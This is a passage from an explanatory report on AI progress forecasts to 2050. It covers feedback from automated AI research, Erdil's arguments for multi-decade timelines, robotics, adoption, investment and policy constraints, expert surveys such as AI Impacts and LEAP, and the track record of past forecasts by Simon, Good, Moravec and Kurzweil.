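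| Groups of AI systems | Many systems divide up work and specialize | Coordination costs, and copies of one model may all think alike |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves AI's code, training data and organization | Slow experiments and a lack of reliable tests |

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. According to one economic study that Genewein and colleagues cite, keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 1.3 years (log₁₀ 18). But this would multiply only the thinking, and the AI researchers would still have to wait for chip factories and chemical reactions.

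Reliable tests may be harder to produce in quantity. An AI system can improve itself only if there is a way to tell better versions from worse ones, and people may be unable to judge work that is better than their own. Systems strongly optimized to score well on automatic tests also find flaws in them. As with reinforcement learning, recursive improvement could therefore go further in mathematics and code, where results are easier to check, than elsewhere.

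Today's models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed, which may also limit progress, as Silver and Sutton's objection to human data suggests. Genewein and colleagues likewise doubt that a model trained only on text from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to form new concepts from observation and test them physically, the speed of experiments will limit its progress. Large groups of human-level systems could still surpass human organizations by working faster and in greater numbers.

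### What the feedback does to a forecast for 2050

Suppose AI takes over its own research in 2030, r stays at 1.2, and the first doubling of effort takes a year. On the simple model, progress would reach some limit by 2038. If AI took over the research in 2040 instead, progress would reach a limit by 2048. In both cases, what AI systems could do in 2050 would depend mainly on how efficient algorithms can become, how many chips exist and how quickly experiments can run, and also on human choices, including any decision to pause. Whether algorithms improved threefold or fivefold a year in the 2020s would have little effect on the capabilities of those systems.

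If the feedback is weak, present trends will matter for much longer. With a fixed stock of chips and the same initial doubling time of one year, 20 years of automated research would make algorithms about a million times as efficient if r = 1, but only 56 times as efficient if r = 0.7.

In practice the stock of chips would grow, and each new chip could run more AI researchers. For r below 1, the model then settles into a steady state in which

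growth rate of efficiency = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of compute

At r = 0.7, the multiplier is 2.3. Algorithms would improve about 2.6-fold a year if compute grew by 50% a year, but only by about 20% a year if compute grew by 8%, as in the fading hardware case after 2041. Weak feedback would make progress in chips matter more, because a hardware slowdown would also slow the automated researchers.

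## What could hold progress back for decades?

If the feedback from automated research proves weak, slower forecasts become more plausible. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, makes a detailed case for them in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil's median estimate is about 20 years until AI can do every job that people can do from home, with about a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

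Erdil's dates have moved earlier. In a podcast with Barnett, he said he had given a figure of 40 years in November 2023 and would now give 30. He had underestimated AI companies' revenue and their progress in mathematics. He doesn't seem to have published a new figure in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows a group of forecasters that includes Erdil, and everyone in the group who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

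### Will revenue growth slow down?

Erdil distrusts forecasts based on how impressive models seem, because nobody knows how impressive a model must be to do a whole job. He prefers to extrapolate revenue. US wages for remote work total about $7.4 trillion a year, and he estimates $20 trillion worldwide. In April 2025, Nvidia's revenue was on course to reach that level in seven or eight years.

Erdil expected growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, reaching $800 billion in 2000, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. In his preferred forecast, Nvidia's growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

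It hasn't slowed yet. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion, comes to $463 billion a year, twice the level of a year earlier. The increase was about $230 billion, while the linear trend Erdil saw in early 2025 would have added only $80 billion. Revenue has 5.4 doublings to go before it reaches $20 trillion, and the date depends heavily on how much growth slows:

| Nvidia's growth after November 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
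|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 10% with each doubling | 2034 |
| Two more one-year doublings, then falls 30% with each | 2037 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling from now on | 2047 |
| Adds $230 billion every year | About 2111 |

Erdil wrote that any slowdown at all would imply multi-decade timelines, but the second row shows that a mild one would not.

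The $20 trillion threshold may also be too high. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, which found that when AI succeeds at METR's benchmark tasks, it costs about 3% of what a person would. That share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If AI did all remote work at 3% of today's wages, it would bring in only $600 billion a year. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it could stay far below $20 trillion even after AI was able to do all remote work.

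### Can software run ahead of everything else?

Forecasts with very short timelines usually assume that AI will automate its own research before most other work. Erdil doubts this because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code, and because he expects limited chips and data to hold back experiments and better algorithms. He still gave about a 10% chance that, sometime within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

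METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled doesn't refute Erdil, since a doubling is far short of tenfold and Anthropic's compute kept growing. But some researchers who follow this evidence now expect automation sooner. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Erdil's doubts, if correct, rule out a sudden jump. On their own they would delay progress by years rather than decades, because compute and ordinary research would continue to improve the models.

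### How much computing power does an AI worker need?

Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and, in Erdil's 2025 estimate, less than ten times faster at online research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder tasks. If it does, AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of today's remote workers to automate all their remote work.

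As a rough threshold, Erdil uses all the brains in the world. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴. Nvidia's data center chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, or one two-thousandth as much. If that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent figure for the whole industry, it will match the brains after

log 2,000 ÷ log 2.6 ≈ 8 years

or around the end of 2032. Slower investment would push this into the mid-2030s or later. Since most people don't do remote work, the real threshold should be lower, so this premise gives little support for a wait until 2045.

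The evidence on cost also goes against Erdil so far. He saw no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically. Yet Wiblin reports that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, even though better chips were available. A shortage explains part of this, but customers must also be getting more value from each chip. Neither the rent nor the 3% figure shows what AI would cost on the tasks where it still fails.

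### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation for this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, was that animals have been evolving better perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so new that people are still bad at it.

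Erdil (2024) adds in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while storing the strengths of the brain's connections would take perhaps 100 terabytes. The genome therefore can't specify those strengths directly. Evolution could only improve the brain's design and how it learns, and it had the most time to do so for old skills vital to survival.

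This suggests a way to predict which skills will be hard for machines. People should differ little in skills that evolution has heavily optimized. In the podcast, Erdil notes that chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much effective compute to get from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. People span the same range, though no person needs 100,000 times as much food as another. Evolution thus left chess skill largely unoptimized, and machines mastered the game early. By the same reasoning, Erdil expected mathematics, software and some art to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

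Events since then fit that order. But Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. Most of the necessary ideas already existed when Moravec was writing, but researchers weren't yet using graphics chips to train networks. So the paradox may help us predict which skills will come late, but not how long they will take.

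Erdil extends the argument to agency, the everyday ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something goes wrong. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although its training data probably included many guides to the game. By mid-2026, a Claude-based manager could run a real shop in San Francisco, though with little long-term strategy. Wiblin reports that the shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. On AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of office work, the best model fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

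Other tests show much faster improvement. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects of this kind. At that pace, weak agency would delay automation by years rather than decades. The main uncertainty is how far training on automatically checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. According to Wiblin, AI companies have published almost nothing on this.

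### What can robots do?

General-purpose robots can handle some unfamiliar objects and places, but they are far from matching a tradesperson. In 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. AI Briefs' *Agents Score Higher but Fail the Same Way* (2026) describes HERO, a system that lets humanoid robots manipulate objects they have never seen. It combines a model that processes images and language with reinforcement learning in simulation, so people don't need to demonstrate each task. HERO cut the error in following an intended hand movement by a factor of 3.2. These are research results, and neither shows that a robot can work unsupervised all day.

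Simulated control is improving quickly. Claude Fable's failure rate fell by about half between its last two versions, from 72.4% to 35.1%. Reaching one failure in 1,000 would take another 8.5 halvings. At one halving a year, that would happen in 2035 in simulation, and real objects are harder to handle.

Robots also gather experience slowly until there are many of them. But a fleet of 10,000, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record 20 million hours of video annually, 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2 learned from. Robots' physical skills could therefore trail AI's ability to do desk work by five to 15 years even if no new obstacle appears. A delay of several decades would require robots to stay too unreliable or expensive for companies to build such fleets. Narayanan warns against counting on such a long delay, because robotics could have a sudden breakthrough as computer vision did.

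### AI as a normal technology

The other well-known argument for long delays is that adoption is slow. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compared AI to electricity and other technologies that changed society gradually. They argue that before a new capability has much economic effect, companies must build products around it, reorganize their work and deal with regulation.

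Their main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came only when they rearranged whole factories around small motors and assembly lines, which took about 40 years. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this kind of reorganization has hardly begun for AI, even in software. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI made that third instant and the rest took as long as before, each engineer could do only 1.5 times as much.

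This argument is mainly about how quickly people adopt AI. An AI system might be able to do every desk job in 2035 while most offices still worked much as they do now. Slow adoption would then delay the economic effects by decades, even if forecasts of AI's capabilities were correct.

Narayanan's group measured reliability separately from accuracy, because an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks or might fail unpredictably on any of them. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), the two camps agree that AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

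Slow adoption can also directly slow gains in capability if a system has to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing itself, with Waymo's driverless cars, which took about 20 years of development and field trials. If each lesson takes a month to collect and depends on the one before, 100 lessons take more than eight years. In medicine, where trials can take 10 to 15 years, only about two consecutive rounds of that length would fit before 2050.

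People who expect faster progress reply that most desk work doesn't require such slow learning. More than a billion people already use AI, so developers can collect many kinds of feedback at once, and AI could plan better experiments. Narayanan accepts that a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, could stop AI from developing like earlier technologies, though he thinks creativity and other abilities that are hard to test would still lag. His argument supports delays of decades in fields that depend on long physical trials, but probably only years in most computer-based work.

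### An investment bust

AI companies have promised to spend money they have yet to earn. Wiblin estimated in July that the industry would invest about $600 billion in 2026 and would need roughly that much revenue every year to earn a good return. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach an annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The company had about $895 billion in spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at that rate. Its revenue was still growing, by 47% that quarter, down from 144% the quarter before.

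If growth fell much further, lenders and shareholders could stop paying for new data centers before the existing ones had earned back their cost. If spending on chips then fell by two-thirds and never recovered, while hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, progress that would take five years at today's pace of tenfold a year would take about 8.4 years. A bust would therefore probably delay progress by years. The delay could last decades if the bust also ended the investment that makes chips better, since hardware gains matter most over long periods.

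Optimists point out that demand for AI is real. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, and that many chips remain in heavy use six to eight years after they were made. After a bust, new owners could buy the chips cheaply and keep training models on them.

### War and export controls

The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies and places. Taiwan makes most of the leading processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The number of these machines grows by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin. A war that closed Taiwan's factories could cut off most new AI chips, and replacing a cutting-edge factory takes four to five years.

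If compute stopped growing for five years, research would continue on existing chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 243-fold, which is about 2.4 years of progress at today's rate of tenfold a year. The interruption would delay progress by about 2.6 years, or closer to five if better algorithms depend on more compute. A long war or repeated destruction of chip factories could extend the delay to decades.

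Export controls have a weaker effect because they mostly change who gets the chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. Such rules can set one country back by years, but they slow the world's leading systems much less, unless they provoke retaliation that cuts off chipmaking materials or equipment.

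### Laws, agreements and pauses

Some AI developers now want the ability to slow AI progress. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. A 90-day wait for each of ten generations of models would delay progress by at most 900 days, or about two and a half years.

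Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In December the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay at one company slows progress little while its smaller experiments and its competitors' training continue.

Binding laws could slow progress more, but none of the main US proposals has passed. The publication Transformer reported in December that one draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A national law might slow American companies by years, and foreign developers could use that time to catch up.

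To delay progress by decades, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chips would have to agree on limits and enforce them for that long. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this could work. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rival states can match leading systems within months.

Chips could be controlled somewhat as uranium is, because large training runs need many of them and few factories can make them. But a limit on chips would weaken as algorithms improved. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year. After ten years, a run at the cap would match a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP using today's methods. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder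 to monitor than a data center. They might accept such measures after a major AI disaster. Without one, political limits seem more likely to delay progress by months or years than by decades.

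## What do researchers and forecasters expect for 2040 to 2060?

AI researchers' forecasts for these decades depend heavily on the wording of the question. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform human workers. The year by which their answers implied a 50% chance of this moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the latest, in December 2024.

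### Four surveys of AI researchers

Those dates are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents leave out anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, so the dates don't account for a long war or a ban on AI research.

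Other respondents answer a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL occurs when every occupation is fully automatable. The jury exception and the focus on feasibility apply to this question too.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
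| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest dates come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). For the 2022 survey, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the first post on the results, gave 2059, while Grace and colleagues later gave 2060.

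The HLMI date moved only slightly earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 16 months that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. If respondents took full account of the evidence each time, they would be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that they may adjust too slowly, but this is weak evidence, because the last two moves may reflect the same surprise. The latest answers predate most of the progress in reasoning models and agents.

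Dates from surveys that use different definitions aren't comparable. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Their definition only required it to do most human professions as well as a typical person, whereas researchers now give about the same dates for a much harder milestone.

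### Every task or every job?

The 2024 respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and in earlier surveys the gap was more than 60 years. Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can do all the tasks that make up any job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. One difference is that before answering the FAOL question, people estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. This may bring the hardest cases to mind, while "every task" in the HLMI question may make people think of short, well-defined exercises. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that nothing disrupts science, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap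 of half a century.

In 2023, respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is closer to respondents' direct estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 24 years, than to their estimate for full automation of labor (FAOL), 93 years. But each respondent judged only one area, and machines won't be able to do everything until the slowest area reaches human level.

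### Years or probabilities?

The form of the answer matters too. Half of the respondents in 2023 named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

| Milestone | Respondents chose the years | Respondents chose the probabilities |
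|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Forecasts put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away in one version of the question and 40 years away in the other. The wording had just as strong an effect on forecasts for a single job, retail sales. Among people who chose probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among those who chose years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

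Asking for the year of a 50% chance may suggest to people that the event is on its way, while asking about the next ten years may remind them how short ten years is. Whatever the cause, many respondents apparently don't have a fixed date in mind. The published results combine both versions of the question, so the 2023 figure of 2047 lies between the quite different answers the groups gave.

### From separate answers to one curve

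To produce a single date, AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. It then averages the curves year by year. The date in the headlines is the year this average reaches 50%.

The curves are gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can't always match a respondent's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers showed 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match all three answers exactly and found that this barely changed the overall results.

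Choosing how to average the curves is harder. Suppose five people put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The mean is about 28%, but the median is 5%. The mean tends to be higher than the median for early dates, because a few confident people pull it up, and lower for late dates, because a few doubters pull it down. In the 2023 survey, the mean probability of FAOL didn't reach 80% until the year 2843. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of the two is close to almost no one's estimate.

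Adamczewski combined the answers for tasks and occupations and preferred the median, though with little confidence that it was better. On this analysis, researchers in 2023 gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%. The same survey can therefore support a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, and news reports have mostly used the earliest.

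### Who answers?

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, or 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions.

Some bias remains. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected HLMI sooner. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these staff expect faster progress, as their chief executives do, a fuller sample would give an earlier date. Sarma and colleagues mention that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it,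 which would make the surveyed dates too early. These biases probably shift the dates by years, much less than the wording of the question, which shifts them by decades.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent answers, from between April 20 and May 11, 2026. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its definition of AGI is unusually exact. A commercially available system must do two things:

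- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

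The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Including it gives roughly

0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039

0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

so even odds come at about 2057. This is only approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The next table compares the result with the 2023 survey.

| Forecast | Milestone | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
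|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| AI researchers, 2023, combined by Adamczewski | HLMI and FAOL | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2039 | About 2057 | 2100 |

(The FAOL row uses Adamczewski's rerun of the calculation, which puts the 50% date six years earlier than Grace and colleagues do.)

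The panel's milestone leaves out physical work, so it should arrive before HLMI. Yet the panel's date for a 50% chance is ten years later than the 2023 survey's and 15 years later than the 2024 survey's, although the panel answered after at least another year of rapid progress. Part of the difference may come from the need for a majority to agree. The panel's membership also differs, as it includes economists and professional forecasters who don't build AI.

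The AI Futures Project's forecasters and most researchers in the Cybernews survey expect something similar much sooner, although the survey used a looser definition of AGI. The panel has already been too cautious about some near-term results. In an earlier round, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that round closed. Test scores can rise quickly while models remain unreliable in real jobs, so this error doesn't show that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI.

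### Predicting what other panelists will say

Many questions about the distant future have no obvious way to be settled, so the institute sometimes has the panel judge the outcome. This led it to misreport an early result. The institute had described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid one was the closest match. Its report presented the answer, 23%, as the probability of the rapid scenario.

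The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability that a majority would choose it. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, while giving almost no chance that a majority would choose it. Another expert would give the same answer if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would.

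The blogger titotal helped expose the problem. According to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But the answer is still a forecast of the panel's opinion. The date would be several years late if skeptical members held out that long after a system first met the definition, and early if members were too easily impressed.

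### Which abilities come first?

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked each respondent when four of 39 narrower tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Those 33 tasks included building a payment website from scratch, folding laundry and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a famous artist's.

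Respondents expected to wait longer for machines that could install the wiring in a house, prove publishable theorems or solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Experts still disagreed widely about the Millennium Prize problems in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of experts in one survey put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

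Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. The two changes were more alike in proportion to the time remaining. If a task was eight years away in the summer of 2022, its date moved a year earlier while more than a year passed, so the remaining wait shrank by over a quarter. The wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, from 37 years to 24. When researchers decide that progress is somewhat faster than they thought, their distant dates move by many more years than their near ones, so long-range medians are very sensitive to recent news.

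Respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople before surgeons and AI researchers. The AI Futures Model assumes nearly the opposite order, with AI research automated early.

In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Applied to the latest HLMI date of 2042, these answers would make vastly superhuman AI unlikely by 2044 but more likely than not by 2072. The typical respondent would therefore expect systems around or somewhat above human level for most of the 2040s and 2050s. Respondents also gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

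### The world of 2040 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, and a 35% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture.

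Among people who answered both times, the expected level had risen over the previous nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most individual answers changed by less than one level. The outcome that superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century".

The median expert also expected AI to use 12% of US electricity in 2040, and 30% of adults to use it every day for company or emotional support. In the 2026 round, 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, while 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

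Economists expect AI to affect growth much less than these comparisons with electricity and farming might suggest. In a survey published in March 2026, they expected growth of about 3.5% a year around 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. At that rate an economy doubles in 20 years, compared with just over seven at the 10% a year that Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI think possible by 2035. Since the economists were assuming rapid progress, doubts about the technology can't fully explain the difference. They must also expect slow adoption, or work that AI can't do, to hold the economy back, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

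## How accurate were earlier forecasts that looked 20 to 30 years ahead?

It is too early to check today's forecasts for 2050, but AI researchers have made predictions 20 to 30 years ahead since the 1950s, and many of the dates have passed. The early predictions were mostly far too optimistic. Some recent ones were too pessimistic, including one whose date for a mathematical breakthrough was 28 years too late.

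### The founders of the field

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the line to 1965, the year it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. Simon was wrong by decades on either date. He wrote more carefully in the full passage, where he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face service. Machines are still weak at much of that work, so he predicted the order of automation better than its date. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would become chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

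The mathematician I. J. Good kept postponing his date for advanced machine intelligence, each time placing it about 16 to 24 years ahead. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the year when machines would start an explosion in science, and in 1970 he expected a machine smarter than any person around 1994.

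In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. No such system existed in 2022, 50 years later, so about 59% predicted it too early. We can't yet score the others, because their answer would fit human-level AI arriving in either 2030 or 2300.

Famous quotations also make the field look more reckless than it was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky angrily denied saying it. Muehlhauser found many errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", which make the denial believable.

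Skeptics had a mixed record too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the programs of the day would fail because they couldn't handle ambiguity and context. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge this remarkably accurate for an outsider. But Dreyfus was wrong to think that digital computers might be near their limits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did better in 1963. He thought that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future but would probably produce few spectacular results for a decade or two. His forecast was easier to get right because he gave no date for success.

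### Did computers become as powerful as predicted?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based the dates in their forecasts on the falling price of computing, so we can check their predictions about hardware separately from their predictions about what it would make possible.

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, which detects edges and motion in a way similar to some computer programs. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that the retina performs a billion operations a second and the brain 100,000 times as many, or 10¹⁴. His first forecasts of when machines would match people were much too early. A 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested that this might happen "perhaps by the next decade". From the mid-1980s he extrapolated computer prices instead of hoping for a crash program,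 and his forecast dates stopped moving later.

The table compares four hardware forecasts with 2026 prices. The first two are from Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) discusses the third, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives the fourth. An H100 chip and its share of a data center cost about $50,000, so a dollar buys around 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. The last column adjusts the original prices for inflation.

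| Forecast | Operations a second | Price | Predicted date | The same money buys in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | About 2030 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 | 2019 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁷ | $1,000 | Early 2030s | 3 × 10¹³ |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were very accurate. Computers passed the target he set in 1988 early, and if prices keep improving 1.5-fold a year, they will reach the one he set in 1998 around 2029. Kurzweil predicted much faster progress than has occurred. The machine he predicted for 2019 is still more than 100 times too expensive, and the target he set in 2005 will probably be missed by a factor of a few hundred in the early 2030s. The comparison also favors today's chips, which reach these speeds only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks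 use.

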